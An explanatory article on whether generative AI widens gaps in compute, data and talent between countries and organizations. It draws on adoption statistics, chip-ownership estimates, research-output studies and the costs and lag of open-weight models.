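# Generative AI and the resource gap between countries and organizations

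## What a resource gap is and how to tell whether it is widening

A resource gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is a difference between countries, or between organizations, in the computing power, data and skilled people they have for building and running AI systems. Economists and computer scientists were writing about such gaps by 2020. The subject drew more attention with the arrival of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. The usual claim is that these systems cost so much to build and run that only a few firms in a few countries can do it, so everyone else benefits less from the technology. The dispute over this claim is partly about facts and partly about arithmetic, because the same figures can show the gap growing or holding steady, depending on how it is calculated.

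### Compute, training and hosting

A generative AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers train the model by repeatedly running it on large amounts of data, measuring its prediction errors, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce those errors. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition that a machine can do in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do it far faster than ordinary processors, and most AI models are trained and run on them. The computing power involved is called compute. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same computing power.

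As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, training would take a thousand of them about six months. The largest models need much more computation.

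Hosting means running a trained model on owned or rented hardware so that people can use it. A single answer takes little arithmetic compared with training, but the hardware has to stay available all the time, and the model's parameters have to fit in its memory. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Even a small clinic that wanted its own copy of such a model would therefore need two of them, or a compressed version of the model. Testing a model for errors or bias also takes compute, because the tester has to run it on thousands of inputs.

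Many organizations rent their compute from hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large data centres. Others get public compute, which a government pays for and allots to researchers, firms or public bodies. Users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, do not have to train it but still have to host it. The resource gap covers compute, data and talent. Compute is the easiest of the three to count, and the term "compute divide" refers only to that part of the gap.

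### The claim in the 2023 framework

"Widening resource gaps" is a heading in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, a framework by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues. They posted a first version as a preprint in 2023, since withdrawn, and the framework is now a chapter in an Oxford University Press handbook (2025). The 2023 version separates effects that can be measured in a model on its own, such as bias or energy use, from effects that appear only once a model is in use in society. It puts resource gaps in the second group, in a category on "ecosystem and environment" that also covers damage to the climate.

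They argue that high financial and resource costs necessarily exclude groups that lack the means to train, evaluate or host models, and that the infrastructure needed for research and development widens gaps, notably between industry and academia and between countries. In their view, whether people can contribute to a system and benefit from it depends on whether they can engage with it, and so on how open the system and its interfaces are. But openness also makes misuse easier, and they note a trend toward closed systems. They cite studies that found the leading research institutions of 1990 to 2014 were concentrated in the United States, and later activity in the United States, the European Union and China, with American activity clustered in coastal cities.

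They recommend that an evaluator identify the resources specific to AI and track them by sector and region. To assess access, the evaluator should first establish its components, including technical details and the ability to audit a system. As remedies, they suggest that policymakers make costly resources such as compute available through applications and grants, and that developers offer simpler interfaces and tools that need little or no programming.

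The advice includes no metric or threshold, so two evaluators could follow it faithfully, count the same chips, and disagree about whether a gap had widened. The word "necessarily" also adds less than it seems to, because it is close to true by definition that groups without the resources to train a model cannot train one. The empirical questions are how many groups are in that position, whether their number is growing, and what they lose by it.

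Taken apart, the passage rests on four premises:

- The resources for AI are concentrated in few hands, and increasingly so.
- Groups that lack the resources cannot contribute to building, testing or running AI systems.
- Groups that do not contribute benefit less.
- Open systems and subsidized resources help.

The worry is justified only if the first three claims all hold. If a country owns almost no GPUs but its hospitals and firms do well with models that others built, chips could keep accumulating elsewhere with little harm to it. Evidence about ownership therefore settles only the question of concentration. The claims about exclusion and openness are also in some tension. The more a research group can do with a downloaded model, the less it matters that the group could never have trained one, although it still has to pay for hosting.

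### Absolute gap, relative gap and share

Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs and a university has 100. The absolute gap is the difference, 900. The relative gap is the ratio, 10 to 1. The company's share of the total is 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%. If both double their GPUs, the absolute gap doubles to 1,800, while the ratio and the share don't change. If the company doubles and the university triples, the absolute gap still grows, to 1,700, but the ratio falls to 6.7 to 1 and the company's share falls to 87%.

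An absolute gap widens when the group in front gains more units than the group behind, and a relative gap widens when the group in front grows faster in percentage terms. If the group in front has ten times as much, the group behind has to grow ten times as fast in percentage terms to keep the absolute gap from widening. When everyone's stock of chips is growing quickly, the absolute gap will almost always widen, so a report that it has widened carries little information. Shares of the total are also an imperfect measure, because a country's share can fall when a third country builds data centres.

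None of these measures shows whether the group that is behind has enough. For the university, the ratio of its 100 GPUs to the number needed for a useful experiment may matter more, and that number also changes.

### An example: who uses generative AI

Microsoft's estimates of generative AI use in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and the Global South show how much the measures can differ. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of people aged 15 to 64 in the North and 14.1% in the South used generative AI in the second half of 2025. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the shares for the first quarter of 2026 at 27.5% and 15.4%.

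A second-quarter report covering 147 economies followed on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives its figures as 28.8% for the North and 16.2% for the South. A Thai item from the news site RYT9 (2026) gives the same northern figure and the same world figure of 18.8%. The two items disagree about the United Arab Emirates, the country with the highest use. RYT9 reports 73.3%, while 凤凰网 reports 70.1%, which is the first-quarter figure and was probably carried over by mistake. The southern figure is still consistent with earlier periods, because the northern, southern and world figures in each period, including this one, imply that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North.

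| Period | Global North | Global South | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio | North's share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 30% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 30% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 31% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 31% |

The last column assumes that the North holds exactly a fifth of the working-age population.

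Measured in percentage points, the gap grew by more than 25% in about a year. The ratio barely moved, and only its rise in the first quarter of 2026 is too large to be explained by rounding. Microsoft says adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South that quarter, which is correct in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). In relative terms, users per head rose by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth seems to have been faster in the South, at about 5.2% against 4.7% in the North, but the gap in percentage points still widened.

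A widening gap in points could mean only that the South is on the same path some way behind. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as everyone who wants the technology has it. If two groups follow the same curve with a fixed delay, the gap in points widens for years before it closes, but their ratio should already be falling. On a standard logistic curve that rises to 100%, the ratio would have fallen from 1.75 in early 2025 to about 1.69 by the second quarter of 2026. Instead it is 1.78. This is some sign that the South is dropping further behind, but a much weaker one than the gap in points suggests, and it rests on four observations and an assumed curve.

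### How Microsoft makes the estimate

The company starts from Windows computers whose users let it collect diagnostic data, known as telemetry, and scales up from there. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the formula:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of the population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

To find the share of Microsoft users who use AI, they take people with at least 90 minutes of recorded usage in a month and count visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. In countries where unusually few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, they blend the national figure with the global average, giving the two equal weight when the sharing rate is half the average. For devices, they estimate the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person and rescale it so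 that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. They base the mobile factor on the ratio of phone to desktop traffic across the whole web, assuming that people divide their AI use between phone and computer in the same way. Finally, they subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both, to avoid counting them twice.

Some of these choices probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The floor of 0.1 raises the estimates for countries with the fewest computers, and the blending lowers them for European countries where use is high. The treatment of phones could err in either direction, and it matters most in the South, where many people have a phone and no computer. Someone in Lagos who uses an assistant only inside a messaging app does not appear in Windows logs and is counted only through the multiplier. The estimate leaves out any use of models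 that run on a local server or behind the scenes in a company's software.

Coverage is also thin in places. Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in Russia and Iran, and partly in China. Most definitions place China in the Global South, where it weighs heavily in any average. Where a country has too little traffic, they give it the average of a group of neighbours. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger all have the same figure in their table, 8.71%. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, since most of these errors recur in every period. But the periods differ in length, with two half-years followed by two quarters.

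### Use, resources and benefit

A gap in AI use differs from a gap in resources. Microsoft points out that the United States leads in AI infrastructure and in developing the most advanced models, yet the country ranked 24th in use at the end of 2025, when 28.3% of its working-age population used AI. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 21st, with 33.0%, still far behind Singapore at 64.3%. Having the chips evidently does not guarantee that a country's people will use AI, and use can be high in countries that train few models.

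Much of the gap in use has causes older than AI. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the North have internet access, against 65.7% in the South. Dividing use by access gives about 31 generative AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. This adjustment lowers the ratio between the two regions from 1.79 to 1.30, so internet access alone accounts for roughly half of the relative gap.

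Misra and colleagues go further and argue that the main barrier is access rather than demand. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet coverage, of those with national estimates in their data, AI users made up 9% of the working-age population but 23% of people online, slightly more than the 20% average elsewhere. I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers, because dividing by a small online population magnifies any error in the estimate.

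 The same division puts Burundi, whose 6.37% is a regional average, at 55% of people online, ahead of Norway at 46%.

Use also does not measure benefit. Countries differ sharply in how well they turn access to AI into productivity, jobs and better public services, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, which lists weak electricity supply, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles. Microsoft's estimates cannot capture these differences because they count someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe during the quarter the same as a programmer who worked with it every day.

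## Who holds the computing power, data and talent

A country can host AI chips that foreigners own, own chips located abroad, or rent chips from someone else. Location and control can differ widely, as at a campus planned for Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 will build and American companies will help operate. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, lists OpenAI as the user of one of the campus's five planned gigawatts. That gigawatt counts toward the United Arab Emirates' total if computing power is assigned by location, but toward the United States' total if it is assigned by user.

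### Where the chips stand

In May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance and China 15%, according to Epoch AI's list of clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gives the same shares. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific computing, now play marginal roles, largely because most of the big technology companies that dominate the field are American. Epoch AI's list is incomplete because it depends on what owners and journalists make public. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

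Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer estimate, from October 2026 and based on trade records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The difference between 75% and 72% is not evidence that the US share fell, because the 75% figure covers known clusters and the 72% figure covers chip shipments.

Customs records are least reliable where people have a reason to evade them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents,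 with some 1.3 million from legal channels or Chinese factories. China would then hold 8% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by that time at the low end of the smuggling range, and 15% at the high end. The American lead is large either way, and Chinese production is unlikely to close it soon, because Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

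Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where anyone can rent AI chips. In October 2023 they listed every region (a group of linked data centres) of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, and recorded which Nvidia GPUs each region offered. They found GPUs in 101 regions across 30 countries. Apart from the United States and China, 15 countries offered the A100 or the newer H100, the chips best suited to training. The study calls these the "Compute North", and India is the only one of them in the Global South. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", offered only the V100, released in 2017, which is adequate for running many models but slow for training them. All other countries, where these providers rent out no GPUs, form the "Compute Desert".

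The census counts regions rather than chips, so it is easy to read too much into its categories. China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions with H100s were American and none was Chinese. Finland falls in the Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates are also in the Desert. Rich countries in this category can build or buy computing power, but poor ones mostly cannot.

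The Oxford researchers later repeated the census with nine providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. The only host in South America was Brazil, and the only one in Africa was South Africa. The 2023 census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the follow-up may have used a stricter definition of an AI chip. If so, the rise from 30 countries to 33 is hard to interpret.

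### An index that cannot count zero

Economists often summarize inequality in a single number. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, use the mean log deviation (MLD). For N countries with computing power x₁ to x_N and an average of μ, the formula is:

MLD = (1/N) × [ln(μ/x₁) + ln(μ/x₂) + … + ln(μ/x_N)]

The mean log deviation (MLD) is 0 when every country has the same amount of compute, and it rises as the countries below the average fall further behind. It measures relative inequality, so doubling every country's compute leaves it unchanged. If a country has no compute, the formula divides by zero and the MLD is undefined, so the analyst has to leave that country out.

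This can make a fall in inequality look like a rise. If two countries have 100 units each and a third has none, the MLD covers only the first two and equals 0. If the third country then buys one unit, it enters the calculation and the MLD rises to 1.13, even though compute is slightly more widely spread. The Theil index, a related measure that can include zeros, falls from 0.41 to 0.38.

Bianchini and colleagues apply the MLD to 56 countries, using the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and report growing disparities. This trend is weak evidence about AI compute. The panel leaves out more than a hundred countries, and the number of countries with a machine on the list has grown, which could by itself raise the MLD. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also point out that most scientific supercomputers were not designed for training AI models.

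The same index works better for research papers, because far fewer countries have no papers. Inequality between countries in AI publications rose sharply over the past decade, while research output as a whole did not become more concentrated. Bianchini and colleagues also find that countries with more supercomputing produce more breakthrough papers, meaning papers that are highly cited and novel. But they compare national totals, and large, rich countries tend to have more supercomputing and more breakthrough papers.

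### Who owns the chips

A country may not fully control a data centre on its territory if a foreign company operates it, because that company must also obey the laws of its home country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2025) used public sources on 193 countries to identify 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operate 18% of the projects, which account for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the figures are 27% and 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies account for 5% of the total value, probably an underestimate because information on China is scarce.

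The 48% is closer to a minimum than to a best guess, because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. If those projects resemble the others, the American share is about 75%. However, project value is a proxy for computing power, and some of the planned projects may never open.

If 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, the other 18% is elsewhere. If American companies run 56% of that remainder, a rough calculation suggests they control about 82% of the world total. Few governments have much independence by this measure. According to ITPro, the Oxford follow-up found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centres run by domestically owned cloud companies, though the study did not look at small local providers.

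A few companies also own most of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents, their holdings rose from 1.7 to 2.4 times those of all other owners combined. The gap widened in both absolute and relative terms, which makes this the best evidence that compute is becoming more concentrated. However, the data cover less than two years and omit some owners.

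The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, the compute outside the five companies would still have grown about fivefold over the same seven quarters.

### Who rents them

Hyperscalers rent out much of the compute they own, so ownership figures overstate how much of it other organizations cannot use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, rent most of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI labs within Google and Meta probably used less than half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, scientific models and other workloads. These estimates are tentative because most of the companies disclose little.

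The share of computing power left to other organizations may shrink. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total grew threefold. At these rates, a developer's share would double in about two and a half years. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, including for universities and startups that rent by the hour. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

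The gap between developers can be wider than the gap between countries. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This comparison leaves out Alibaba and other large Chinese companies, so it does not measure the gap between the US and Chinese industries.

Renting computing power from abroad also makes location matter less, at least for training. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that developers can usually send training jobs to American data centres without losing much performance. Distance matters more for applications such as voice assistants, where users notice a delay. It can still inconvenience developers. Futurism's *Artificial Inequality*, citing a New York Times report, describes how engineers at Qhala, a Kenyan startup building a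 language model for African languages, squeeze their work into the early morning, when most American programmers are asleep and speeds are better.

### Universities and companies

Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. American developers accounted for 59 of the year's notable models and Chinese developers for 35. The list favours large and widely used models, so it omits some of what universities contribute, but it suggests that they have largely stopped building such models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that Epoch AI found no notable model from 2024 that originated in academia.

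The two computer scientists also cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Renting four H100s around the clock for a year would cost about $105,000, assuming $3 an hour for each. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

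The resulting ratio of six to one is only a rough guide. List prices exceed what the AI costs OpenAI to run, and the two figures are two years apart. They also measure different things, since the academics reported the chips they run experiments on, while OpenAI reported its researchers' use of AI models for tasks such as writing code. OpenAI's figure presumably leaves out the chips for its researchers' own experiments. If so, the gap in experimental compute is wider than six to one.

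Universities also differ in how much they spend on computing research. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending in a group of 57 American computing departments rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed.

### Does less compute mean less research?

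Most AI research does not need a frontier company's hardware. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and a survey of 229 first authors. Academics led 4,851 of the papers and industry researchers led 1,425. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, with no strong difference between academia and industry.

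The data behind this result are patchy. Only about 17% of the papers give a GPU count. Hao and colleagues were able to check the text against the author's own answer for 140 papers. In 46% of these, the research had used more GPUs than the text disclosed, often for experiments left out of the paper. They also classified each paper by its senior author's first affiliation, so a professor's paper counts as academic even if the research ran on a company's chips.

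Research on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than other research, but only 13% of the papers dealt with it. Citations rose only modestly with the number of GPUs. They rose more clearly with total computing speed, and industry dominates the high end of that measure.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measures each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs in the largest reported setup by the chip's rated speed. For the years 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers on this measure held 84% to 90% of the reported computing power but received only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. They would have received about 20% of each if compute made no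 difference, so there is some advantage in citations. After adjustment for factors such as topic and year, ten times the computing power is associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Adding compute to the statistical model increases the share of variation in citations that it explains by less than half a percentage point.

Only 38.5% of the papers gave enough detail for this analysis. Unlike Hao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues find clearly higher computing power in papers with industry authors. They also find that the median setup grew from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion, the rated speed of four A100 GPUs, in 2025. A group that had typical hardware in 2020 and did not upgrade was far below the median by 2025.

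The larger problem is that published papers leave out research that nobody attempted. If 100 academics each had one good idea, and 60 needed four GPUs while 40 needed 400, the 60 would run their experiments and publish. The other 40 would pick a smaller question or give up. Every academic paper would then use about four GPUs, so citations would not show the effect of having so few, however valuable the 40 lost ideas were. Hao and colleagues did include 613 rejected or withdrawn papers, but that research had still been done. Research at the other extreme is missing too, because companies no longer publish the details of their most expensive models.

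Both studies are good evidence against the claim that researchers without much compute cannot contribute. They offer little evidence about how much more those researchers would contribute with better access, or about which questions they avoid. A better test would follow researchers whose access changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas, such as a lottery for time on a cluster.

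### Data

Data holdings cannot be totaled in a common unit, as computing power can be in H100s. Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, so one group can use it without leaving less for others. Access to data differs between groups because of permission and price, and for some languages because little text exists.

Much of the text on the public web is open to anyone with the means to collect and clean it. Publishers and online forums increasingly charge for the rest. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the forum site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. That is more than a computing department at the 90th percentile in Allen and Taufer's figures spends on research in a year. The full extent of such advantages is hard to measure because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training datasets, according to Stanford HAI.

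Careful data preparation can partly make up for a model's smaller size. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to removing duplicates and low-quality material from the OLMo model's training data. But on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, an OLMo 3 model scored 78%, while the other models in the comparison scored above 90%.

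Money helps less with languages that have little written text online, because there is no large archive to license. Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data generated by models does not yet replace real data in pre-training. Someone has to record or write new material with the language's speakers, and a local group such as Qhala may be better placed to do that than a company in California. A country with few chips could therefore have an advantage in language data.

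### Talent

Skilled people have been moving from universities to companies for over a decade. In 2011 about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry, and by 2022 about 71% did, according to the 2024 AI Index. Two of the reasons are pay and access to computing power, so organizations with less computing power can fall further behind in talent too. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta recruited for its new AI lab in 2025, it offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

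The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone. This means the inflow was still at about 55% of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the decline came in a single year. Another year or two of data would show whether the drop lasts. Even a much smaller inflow adds to the American total, so the decline slows the concentration of talent without reversing it.

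Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI authors and inventors relative to population, about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants each. China has the most AI publications and total citations. It accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, though it has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute.

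## Whether access to models built by others closes the gap

A hospital with no GPUs can use an AI model trained by a company in another country. How much the hospital gains depends on what the company lets it do with the model, what that costs, and whether someone can cut off the hospital's access. The third premise, that groups which do not build AI systems benefit less from them, depends largely on these terms.

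### Four levels of access

Most people use a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT. A firm that wants a model inside its own software can pay to use an application programming interface (API), through which the software sends requests to the developer's servers. Some developers let anyone download the model's parameters, also called weights, and a few publish the training data and code as well. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) uses the word "open" for everything from weights alone to weights, code and data.

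| Access | Use | Adapt | Audit | Reproduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | In the developer's app | Instructions and uploaded files | Reading answers one by one | Nothing reliably | Free, or a subscription |
| Paid API | In the customer's own software | The same, plus extra training if the developer offers it | Automated tests on thousands of inputs | Test results, while the developer keeps that version running | A fee for each token |
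| Weights | On any suitable hardware, even offline | Extra training on the user's own data | The same, plus the model's internal workings | Test results, indefinitely | Hardware and engineers, or a hosting company's fee |
| Weights, data and code | The same | Any stage of training | The same, plus the training data | The whole model | The same, plus a full training run |

Even when a model can be downloaded, its licence can forbid some uses. Epoch AI (2026) classifies Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in use and Zhipu's GLM-5 as unrestricted.

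Even if a model were completely open, most groups could not reproduce it. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100 GPUs would need five and a half months to do this, and renting them at $3 an hour each would cost roughly $12 million. A university group with four H100s would need more than a century. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that researchers in this position are formally free to challenge companies' claims about their best models but have no practical way to do so.

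### What hosting costs

Downloading weights is usually free, so most of the cost of hosting comes from the GPUs needed to hold them in memory. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte H100. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 H100s.

| Model size | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | Minimum number of H100s | Rent per year at $3 an hour each |
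|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 2 | 64 GB | 1 | $26,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | $342,000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 | $473,000 |

The last row is Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which came out in July 2026 and stores most of its weights at about half a byte each.

A model's advertised size can mislead about how much computation it needs. Kimi K2.6 has one trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any given token, according to ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model that contains many blocks of parameters and selects a few of them for each token. It needs about as much computation per token as a 32-billion-parameter model, but it must keep all one trillion parameters in memory because the next token may require any of the blocks.

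The numbers in the table are also lower bounds, since a server needs spare memory for the text it is processing. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for regular service with Kimi K3, according to the hosting company Northflank. At $3 an hour each, 64 would cost about $1.7 million a year, and the newest chips cost more.

Most of the cost of running an open-weight model on rented servers is the same whether the model answers ten questions a day or a million. Sixteen H100s, or two standard servers, rent for about $420,000 a year. That is about $4 per employee for a company with 100,000 staff and $4,200 for one with 100. Small organizations can avoid this fixed cost by paying a hosting company by the token, though they give up some of the control that made open weights attractive. Because anyone may host an open-weight model, several hosts can compete on price.

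Organizations that can't run the largest models can also use smaller ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, a clinic with one good consumer GPU can run models that are about a year behind the best.

### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that, on an index that combines many tests, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had put the lag at three months in October 2025.

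Other tests give longer lags. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, to be similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in October, and a British government institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

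Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, sets score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The lag has since grown to four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

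Developers of open models may be training on public benchmark questions, or on very similar material, which would make their models look better than they are. Scores on private benchmarks can also be misleading. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some material from one private benchmark, which could have raised its models' scores.

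Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier, at least by the figures of its developer, Moonshot. On the 33 benchmarks, excluding vision tests, for which Moonshot gives scores for both Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 is ahead on 13. Fable 5 had come out only about five weeks earlier. The comparison may understate Fable 5's abilities, though, because on some tests its safety filters sent a large share of the tasks to a weaker model. Moonshot also charges well below the prices of competing closed models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

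Open-weight developers have kept up while using far less computing power. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5 about the same score as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used an estimated 86 times as much training compute, though Epoch AI labels the Grok compute figure speculative. Some of the saving may depend on closed models. In a November 2026 report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models by collecting their outputs through fraudulent accounts. If the committees are right, the lag could lengthen once American companies get better at preventing this.

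A six-month lag matters little to an organization that wants to summarize documents, if the best model from six months ago already did that well. It matters much more in direct competition, such as when a bank defends its network against attackers who may have a newer model.

### Who adopts them

The House committees examined the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash, which runs a delivery service, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that such firms choose Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, customizable and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and because no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use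 Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

This is good evidence that open weights are useful to firms that did not train them, but weaker evidence that they narrow the resource gap. The three companies the committees chose as examples are well funded and have their own engineers, and a firm that can adapt Qwen to its own support cases could also have paid for an API.

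### Dependence and misuse

Having a copy of a model does not enable anyone to train the next one. Much of the skill lies in preparing data and learning from failed experiments, and outsiders can learn little about either from the weights. Published research helps more. South Korea's A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters, comes from a government project for "sovereign" AI. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers drew on Moonshot's published findings when they chose the number of attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to one another. But South Korea already had the engineers and money to act on those findings.

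Users of open weights may also replace dependence on one supplier with dependence on another. The House committees describe China's open releases as a deliberate, partly state-funded strategy to make other countries dependent. They point out that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A July 2026 document from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton similarly calls for foreign customers to build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies".

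Dependence on downloaded weights is milder in one respect, because the supplier cannot switch them off. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen models tomorrow, Airbnb's copies would keep running. But they would fall further behind the frontier every month, and the committees estimate that replacing an embedded model can take months of work. Marciniak also points out that a choice of models does little for a user's independence if they all run on the same company's cloud or chips.

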